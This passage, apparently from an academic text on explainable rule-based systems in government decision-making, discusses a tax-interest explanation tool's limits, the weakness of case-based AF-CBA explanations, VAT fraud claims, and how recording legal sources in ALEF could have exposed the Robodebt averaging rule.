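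The people who build the system can ask other questions, such as whether it uses every variable and whether it can produce every result it should. In one example, asking these questions revealed that nothing in the model supplied the start and end dates of the interest period.

Displaying the rule that produced the decision avoids the main weakness of AF-CBA. If that rule states the law correctly, the explanation also justifies the result. It doesn't rely on past cases, so nobody has to guess why an earlier official wrote "fraud".

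The tool cannot recalculate anything, so it can answer "what" and "why" questions but not "what if" or "why not". For example, a taxpayer could not use it to find out how much interest an earlier payment would have saved. Yet the Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case that this kind of answer might satisfy the right to an explanation. The tool also cannot detect contradictions between rules. Zuurmond and colleagues described how it works but did not measure whether it helped staff or taxpayers.

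Rules of this type are not enough to identify fraud. For claim *f*, a similar tool could show that the law refunds VAT only on purchases the business made, and that the auditor had entered "no" for the two machines. The tool could not check that entry, so the file would still need the register copies and the note of the visit.

Recording the legal source of each rule could be more useful against errors that affect everyone. People who build rules in ALEF can attach a legal source to each one. If Robodebt had used such a system, its builders would have had to leave the source for the averaging rule blank or cite a law that did not permit it, and any official or lawyer who checked the source could have noticed the problem.
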